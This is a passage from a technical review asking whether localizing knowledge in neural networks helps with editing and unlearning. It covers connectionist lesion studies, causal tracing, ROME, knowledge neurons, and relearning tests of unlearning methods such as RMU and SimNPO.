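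Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced opposite deficits of this kind in a network that had no module for either sort of word. Cutting connections from the letter units mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but the concrete words got more help from the clean-up units because they had more features of meaning. A selective deficit may therefore show only that one kind of knowledge depends more than another on the damaged part. It does not establish that only that knowledge depends on the part, which clean removal requires.

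Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They damaged 100 copies, cutting between 10% and 80% of the connections. When they cut connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Cutting connections among meaning units produced deficits only on concrete words. The mixed result counts any copy that did even slightly worse on concrete words, so it is less impressive than it sounds. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in another network to the two tails of a bell curve, because with enough damaged copies, a few will show a large deficit in each direction. The same objection applies to researchers who try many ablations on a language model and report only the most selective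 one.

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) found opposite deficits within a single small network. The network had 8 inputs, 16 intermediate units and 8 outputs. Its task was to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions.

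| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one intermediate unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different intermediate unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling all weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Bullinaria and Chater thought that a few units had a large influence on the output but no identifiable function of their own, although the results could easily suggest that the first unit stored the exceptions and the second stored the rule. The network had only about twice as many intermediate units as the task required. Ordinary significance tests did not guard against mistaking a unit's influence for a specialized function. Among 10,000 trials with random weights, 85 showed a difference between rule and exception errors so large that, according to the test,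 only one should have.

The effect disappears in larger networks, and Bullinaria (2005) explains why in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Each output unit adds up contributions from the intermediate units. If the contributions are 5, −4.5 and 0.5, their total is 1, and removing the first changes it to −4, which reverses the answer. If 100 contributions of 0.01 make up the same total, removing one hardly matters. In Bullinaria's simulations, many contributions exceeded the total when the network had 30 intermediate units, but very few did when it had 100. He estimates that avoiding the effect can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units.

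In networks of that size, the double dissociations became single ones. With other factors held equal, random damage destroyed exceptions before regular items and rare items before common ones. This roughly reverses the order of learning, because the items a network learns first usually end up furthest from the point where an answer changes from right to wrong. If crude damage to a language model removed its knowledge of virology and spared its grammar, that would not show where the virology was stored, because rare knowledge may fail first wherever the network stores it.

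Bullinaria later found an exception to his conclusion. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, he could produce opposite deficits even in a fully distributed network, but only by carefully matching the kind and amount of damage. He sees no real conflict with Plaut, whose two damage sites clearly had different functions, and thinks they disagree mostly about what to call a module. Chater came to think that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover structure, so each case needs its own evidence.

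Random damage can also fail to reveal existing modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which long multiplication and long division each have a module of 100. Removing 10 units at random would spare a given module about 5% of the time, but removing 50 would spare it only about once in five million times. The lack of selective losses in large, randomly damaged networks is therefore only modest evidence that engineers, who can choose which weights to cut, won't find a removable part in a language model.

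Retraining can also make damage look more selective than it was. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that had learned to read single words, and at first found only a small difference in how word frequency affected regular and irregular words. After retraining, the difference became a strong dissociation. Many unlearning methods also train on a retain set, so a selective result may be due as much to that training as to the location of the knowledge.

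Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared what each unit did in the intact network with the effect of removing it. They trained networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, though with a different type of unit, and removed one intermediate unit at a time. In the network they describe in detail, ten units responded to single digits, and removing one of these generally impaired performance on the rule. Three responded to the exceptions, and removing one of these impaired performance on the exceptions. The other three had no clear role, and removing one had little effect. So selective deficits can reflect real specialization even in a small network, contrary to what Bullinaria and Chater inferred from theirs.

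The match was less exact in a network that classified logical arguments. Removing one unit left the network unable to solve "if … then" problems and caused no errors on the others. But the unit also responded to "not both … and" problems, which the remaining units could evidently solve without it, so the ablation revealed only part of what the unit did. Deleting it would seem to cause no collateral damage, but would leave the network with less redundancy for the "not both … and" problems.

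## Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Connectionist networks were small enough for researchers to remove every unit in turn. From about 2021, researchers working on language models developed quicker ways to find the parts involved in a single fact, and used the results to choose which weights to edit. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

### Causal tracing

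Causal tracing measures how much a model's answer depends on its activity at one point in the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. Clean run: the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector for every token after every layer.
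2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.

The researchers repeat the third step for every token and layer. The effect of each vector is the probability it brings back:

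effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP blocks had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

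Tracing restores activity, and the activity at layer 15 includes everything earlier layers added. If restoring it has a large effect, the model uses that information, but the test doesn't show which weights supplied it. Tracing the MLP blocks separately narrows the search, but researchers usually restore five or ten neighboring blocks together to get a clear effect, so the method cannot easily single out one layer.

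### MLP blocks as memories

The focus on MLP blocks goes back to a proposal by Geva and colleagues that these blocks work as key-value memories. Each block has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's vector into the activities of a wide row of neurons, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The second has a column of weights *v*ᵢ for each neuron, and the block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activity:

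output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

On this view, the input that excites a neuron is a key, and the neuron's column is the value that the key retrieves.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the individual neurons behind a fact in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by raising its activity from zero to its normal value *w̄* and adding up the effect on *P*, the probability of the right answer:

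score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα.

Here α is the fraction of the neuron's original activity, and it runs from 0 to 1. Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching off that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings they tried for a fact, and called them knowledge neurons.

They found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model's MLP blocks. The number is small partly because they adjusted a threshold until the average for each type of fact fell between two and five. Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29% of its original value. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a larger effect from zeroing ten neurons chosen by a different score, which lowered the probability from 21.5%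 to 9.2% in Llama-7B.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole types of fact by zeroing the columns of 20 neurons. They measured the result by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on those facts and by 1% on other facts. Erasing places of work raised perplexity by 141% on those facts and by 10% on other facts.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

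Meng and colleagues treated the whole second matrix as the memory, with the full pattern of neuron activity as the key. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the matrix in one layer so that the key for the Space Needle retrieves a value that leads to, say, "Paris":

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- *W* is the original matrix and *Ŵ* the edited one.
- *k*\* is the key, the neurons' activity at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
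- *v*\* is the new value. A gradient search finds an output that makes "Paris" likely but barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
- *C* records how the neurons' activities vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edited matrix gives exactly *v*\* for *k*\*.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

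The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that this regularity can be used to identify the edited layer afterwards.

The formula also gives the collateral damage within the edited layer. For another subject with key *k*, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This ratio is 1 for the Space Needle and 0 for a subject whose key does not overlap with the Space Needle's key after *C* corrects for activity common to most text. If another Seattle landmark had an *r* of 0.2, it would receive a fifth of the change. How much an edit aimed at one fact affects similar subjects therefore depends on how separately the model represents them.

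Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the true answer, that answer was still the more likely one in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. Editing knowledge neurons succeeded in only 28.7% of cases. ROME worked best in the middle layers, where the average traces were also strongest. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle blocks store facts.

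Two later methods extend ROME. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. However, when Boglioni and colleagues made particular weights store invented profiles, they found that AlphaEdit's changes were not concentrated in those weights. Editing methods also succeed much less often in more realistic tests, according to work by Yang and colleagues cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026).

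### Testing the assumption fact by fact

Average traces and average editing success can peak in the same layers even if a fact's own trace doesn't help predict which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared the two for individual facts. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and then used ROME to insert a false answer separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

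ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest traces outside that range, for example in layers 16 to 20. Editing at layer 6 still worked, with an average score of 99%. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its success score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

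These percentages exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so nearly all of the variation was between the last layer and the rest. Editing probably fails at the last layer because no attention heads remain to carry the new result from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Almost every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with measures that varied more. For reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The main conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and among the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

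Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task for the comparison, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. They also tested more editing methods, including fine-tuning five neighboring layers. The table shows how much of the variation in editing success is explained by the choice of layer alone, and by layer and tracing together.

| Aim of the edit | ROME, layer | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
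|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Produce the corrupted run's answer | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The relation was clearest in the last task, Fact Forcing, which Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even there, tracing added only 3.2 points for fine-tuning, and the task has little practical use. Tracing added almost nothing in the task closest to unlearning, which is making the true answer less likely.

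### Why a good trace can be a poor guide

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose that three layers add 2, 5 and 1 points to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 8, and nothing to the score for "Paris". The trace would be strongest at the second layer. But an edit that makes the third layer add 10 points to "Paris" would also change the answer, while leaving all 8 points for "Seattle" in place.

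Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. It is unclear how interchangeable the layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a study of layer order by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers can change places with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Neighboring layers may be interchangeable even if distant ones are not.

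Tracing was arguably still useful at a coarser level. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their experiments also covered only short English prompts about simple facts, in models no larger than 6 billion parameters. Most editing research has the same limitation, according to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), because a simple fact is a clear target and makes success easy to measure.

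The traces may also be too unstable to predict much. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is located pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Rephrasing a question presumably doesn't move a fact between weights, so the lack of correlation may be partly due to measurement noise. That would make a single trace even less useful for choosing a layer to edit.

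More recent results for another kind of model are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in hidden words in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in later layers where tracing effects had weakened. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was measured across layers and not across individual facts within a layer.

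Recent papers differ on whether to trace a fact before editing it. *CounterMoral* (2026) skips tracing and applies ROME at a software package's default layer. *Moir* (2026) uses tracing to choose a band of seven layers, but adds constraints to protect other knowledge because the weights there "do not store facts in isolation". Tracing may also need to be repeated after further training, a problem that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines.

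### Does a successful edit show that the place was right?

Researchers often argue in the other direction too, editing a likely location and treating the change in behavior as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted those heads' activity toward the pattern for true answers.

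Shifting the activity of these heads made the model's answers both truthful and informative far more often than doing the same to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the same activity had determined both the choice of heads and the direction of the shift, which may have favored the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as training across all the attention layers, and in many cases the random heads did too.

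Sixteen heads might offer enough freedom to produce almost any behavior. Wang and Veitch next tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked as well as the full training. None of the five had stood out in the probe. If the sample was representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness, so success with any one of them is little evidence that truthfulness is located there.

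Truthfulness may be unusually easy to edit. The model may already store many of the true answers, so an edit only needs to make it more likely to output them, and edits in many places could do that. There might be fewer places where an edit can change one specific fact. But ROME's high scores across most layers of GPT-J suggest that simple facts can also be edited in many places.

### Looking for memories in known places

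A better test of localization is to put a memory in a known place and see whether a method can find it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, before Boglioni and colleagues built a similar test for unlearning. Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences that the models had not seen in training, about things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of a model, updating only the output weights of a small random set of MLP neurons.

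All five localization methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, searches for a small set of neurons that lets the model reproduce the text with the others switched off. When 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the neurons holding the sentence in three of the four models. The scoring method behind knowledge neurons did worse. Chang and colleagues think this is because it scores each neuron separately, while Hard Concrete tests many together. Scoring neurons one at a time would also miss any text stored in duplicate.

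Ordinary training does not confine a text to a small set of neurons, so Chang and colleagues also tried to delete passages that models had memorized in their original training. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest for a passage, about 1,500 neurons. Accuracy in reproducing that passage fell by 57.1 percentage points, and accuracy on other memorized passages fell by 4.8 points. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the drops were 57.7 and 14.7 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by less than one point. When neurons in Pythia were chosen by knowledge-neuron scores instead, accuracy on other passages fell by only 4.9 points, but accuracy on the target passage also fell less, by 32.3 points.

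The damage to other passages was uneven. Deleting one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and deleting a quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible could harm quotations from the other two sources. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect such quotations, so the passages may have appeared together in training. They leave open whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages or the method failed to separate them. On average, the overlap looks smaller than Boglioni and colleagues' description of largely shared neurons suggests, but related passages matter most for removing a subject such as virology.

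Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons across 47 layers with switching off the same number in a single layer. Using the knowledge-neuron scores, they found that switching off neurons across many layers removed much more of the passage. The only exception was layer 1, where switching off neurons also badly damaged the other passages. A memorized passage therefore seems to depend on many layers, so searching for one best layer looks misguided, at least for text that a model reproduces word for word.

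### What an edit reveals about storage

A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can control the answer to the prompts tested, but not that they stored the old answer, because the new signal may outweigh the old one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction and classes editing as suppression of behavior, because tracing finds only the most prominent site of a fact and not every place that contributes to it.

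A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the edited weights may hold nothing relevant or may hold the fact at a point where changing it cannot affect the answer. Even Hase and colleagues' test of making a true answer less likely measured only the model's output, so it doesn't show whether finding the right weights would help to remove a fact permanently rather than hide it. In the example with three layers, an edit to the third layer hides "Seattle", and any later training that undoes the edit brings it back. An edit would have to find and remove all three contributions, of 2, 5 and 1 points, to leave nothing to bring back.

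## Does aiming at the right weights make unlearning last?

Most editing methods choose which weights to change, but most unlearning methods let training change any weight, or any weight in a few layers. Some researchers restrict training to the weights that seem to store the knowledge, hoping to cause less collateral damage and make the unlearning more permanent. They disagree about whether this works, partly because they test for different things.

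### Two ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes the text harder for the model to predict. On its own this badly damages the rest of the model, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain,

where both terms are the usual prediction loss. Each weight then changes by

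w ← w + η · (∂L_forget/∂w − α · ∂L_retain/∂w).

A large ∂L_forget/∂w means that a small change to the weight would make the forget set harder to predict. The weight may not store anything from the forget set, because a weight that only carries the answer to the output can have just as large a gradient.

Prediction loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can go on distorting a model long after it has stopped giving the unwanted answers. SimNPO, a newer method, prevents this by weakening the push as the model forgets. If we leave out a constant margin, it multiplies each example's update by

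2q / (1 + q), where q = p^(β/n).

Here *p* is the probability of the whole answer, *n* is its length in tokens, and β is a setting. With β = 10, the multiplier is about 0.52 when the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.002 when it gives each token 0.5. The shrinking multiplier protects the model, but it also nearly stops training once the answer becomes unlikely, even if the knowledge behind it is intact.

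Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, works on the model's internal activity and ignores its answers. It minimizes L_forget + α · L_retain, with

L_forget = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set,

L_retain = Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set.

- *h*(t) is the vector for token *t* at one chosen layer of the model in training.
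- *h*₀(t) is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model.
- *u* is a random direction, fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far to push along it.

After RMU training, text from the forget set produces much the same meaningless vector whatever it is about, so later layers have little information to use. RMU is already localized to some extent. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer chooses both the layer where the loss applies and the layers that training may update. But developers tune these settings to get good results, and the settings don't show where the knowledge is.

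A model could satisfy RMU's objective without losing any knowledge if the updated layers learned to recognize text about viruses and add a large vector along *u* to what they already compute. RMU also has little effect on some models. Atil and colleagues tested it on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines performance on WMDP with general ability. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral but by no more than 0.01 on the other three.

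### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A relearning test should compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, but few researchers can afford to train that second model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to manage without it:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
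2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on a random four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining teaches the model nothing about the facts tested in the last step, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the information must still have been in the weights and the unlearning method had only suppressed it. Retraining on some facts can undo the suppression for all of them, much as retraining on some words restored others in the 1986 network.

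Deeb and Roger also define removal as complete when the weights after unlearning contain no information about the true answer. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the true answer, and *I* is the mutual information between them. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning fully removed the date, the final weights would not differ predictably between the two cases. Retraining is a practical way to check whether any information remains.

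They ran the test mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts by gradient difference, by RMU, or by training on wrong answers, and considered only runs that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Three of their datasets covered facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. On all three, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

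That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is about four fifths of the original margin over chance. Most of the knowledge had still survived unlearning. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of event years.

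The result was different for the fourth collection, which consisted of invented people with random birth years that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little seems to have been left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. This is a reason for caution about the many unlearning experiments that use invented facts.

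The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew to be present. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught the first half a set of birthdays. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second, so the weights that stored the birthdays couldn't change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays was 82%. On an ordinary test, this would have looked like selective forgetting, but retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

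A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not expose the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. Prompts alone can also provide evidence of suppression. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing keywords can revive supposedly forgotten knowledge, and that methods which avoid this tend to damage the model too much.

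### Does it matter which weights change?

If unlearning usually leaves the stored knowledge in place, changing the weights that store it seems an obvious remedy. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) reported strong results from restricting existing unlearning algorithms to a small set of weights, chosen using ideas from memorization research. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, selected whole attention heads and MLP neurons because they thought choosing individual weights was too error-prone. They reported better resistance to relearning.

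Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such results depend on finding the right weights in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They took two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and made them unlearn a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. They measured memory by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete by itself. A model that needs the first three of an answer's ten tokens to get the rest right scores about 0.7.

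Comparing unlearning methods at a single point can be unfair because one may have forgotten more while another retained more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions. They plotted forgetting against retention for each blend and measured the area under the curve, with a larger area meaning a better trade-off.

They first used three attribution methods to rank the value vectors, the columns *v*ᵢ in the MLP blocks, and allowed unlearning to change only the top 10%. In the Llama model, the three methods gave areas between 0.491 and 0.525. Changing a random 10% did best, with an area of 0.529, and the random choice also did best in the other model.

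The attribution methods might just have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues next arranged to know the right ones:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, to serve as the standard for removal.
2. They taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

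They repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds. Aiming at the right vectors made no clear difference on either of two measures of the trade-off, and the smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. With RMU on Llama, for example, the area was 0.502 for the right vectors and 0.506 for the wrong ones. Five seeds can't prove that two conditions are equal, but the average gap in area never exceeded 0.018.

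Unlearning methods that work on a model's output might miss the benefit of targeting the right weights, so Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP block directly to match the output of the same block in the standard model. Updating the wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as updating the right ones.

This is good evidence that a model can stop giving answers, and even show internal activity like that of a model that never learned them, while the weights that stored them stay the same. But Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models afterwards, so they could not tell whether targeting the right vectors would have made the unlearning last longer. They had also fine-tuned the facts into the models, which may have made the facts unusually easy to remove. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether their findings apply to ordinary training, in which every weight can change.

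### Aiming at the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did test for relearning and found that the choice of weights mattered. Like Meng and colleagues, they separate two stages of recall: lookup, in which MLP layers add facts about a subject to its vector, and extraction, in which later layers turn those facts into an answer. They expected causal tracing and similar methods to favor the extraction layers, because these methods measure effects on the output. Editing those layers could leave the fact in place for other parts of the network to use.

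They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activity at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen components and keeping the number of trained weights equal across most of the methods they compared.

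They retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts when they had edited the locations that causal tracing identified, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. Models edited in the lookup layers also gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions, while other edits mostly failed to carry over to that format.

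Probe results suggested why. After edits based on causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, probes detected the new sport earlier in the network and more consistently than with any other method.

Random guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is a plain accuracy score, it is below chance, probably because the model still gives the false sport it was taught. The score therefore doesn't establish that the original answer is almost entirely gone. The experiment may instead show that a new answer is harder to dislodge when training writes it into the lookup layers.

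The relearning result also comes from only one of Guo and colleagues' tasks. When they edited every athlete in a sport, retraining on half of them naturally led the model to name that sport for the others too. When they edited more varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever weights they had changed. For those facts, editing the lookup layers still worked better on reworded and multiple-choice questions, but retraining could not show whether it was more permanent than the other methods.

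The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues measured whether a model stops giving the targeted answers while keeping others, and many sets of weights can achieve that. Guo and colleagues found the largest differences when they changed the question format or retrained the model, and Lee and colleagues tried neither.

The "wrong" weights were also different in the two studies. Lee and colleagues scattered both sets of vectors at random over the whole model, so the wrong vectors were usually in the same blocks as the right ones. A block's output is the sum of its active vectors. If a stored vector adds 5 to some signal, changing another vector in the block to subtract 5 cancels it before any later layer receives it. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the calculation, and a change in the extraction stage comes too late to cancel the signal this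 way. Both results could hold if it matters which layers unlearning changes but not which vectors within them.

Lee and colleagues' result rules out the stronger claim that unlearning must change the weights that store the knowledge to work at all. It doesn't settle whether further training would undo such a cancellation. Finding out would require knowing where the knowledge is stored and running a relearning test.

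### Unlearning knowledge from known weights

LACUNA, the test that Boglioni and colleagues published in July 2026, has both. It uses OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each of its six groups of invented profiles has its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers chose 5% because neither model memorized the profiles well enough to be usable when a group had only 1% or 2%.

Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the two sets had separate weights. Boglioni and colleagues tested four details: email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number. For each weight they calculated several measures, including how much unlearning had changed it and whether that change reversed the effect of training on the profiles. The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere.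 It is 1 when unlearning targets the forget groups' weights perfectly and 0.5 when it changes weights indiscriminately. They judged each method by the measure most favorable to it.

The researchers compared an oracle with SimNPO and with two methods that choose where to edit, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. The oracle was plain gradient difference, restricted to the weights they knew held the forget set. The table gives the results for email addresses. All columns except the last are for the 1-billion-parameter model.

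| Method | Localization score | Forgotten details still reproduced | Retained details reproduced | Change in MMLU score | Change in MMLU score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

SimNPO scored 0.515, barely better than chance, even though it suppressed most of the addresses. It scored between 0.512 and 0.516 for the other details and in the larger model. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning can succeed on the surface without changing the right weights. The oracle scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only the right weights.

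To see what would resurface, the researchers trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other profiles it had memorized. They then questioned it about 100 profiles it was meant to have forgotten and counted a profile as leaked if the model revealed the detail even once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, a large share of profiles leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. AlphaEdit's leaks are weak evidence about whether unlearning lasts, because even before any further training the model still reproduced 63% of the material it was meant to forget.

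The oracle had no such advantage for phone and license numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack equally well even though it targeted weights almost at random. For license numbers, the two methods leaked the same profiles. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some profiles are harder to unlearn. Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, also find that the same procedure reliably erases some items but not others, and attribute this partly to the circuits a model uses for each item.

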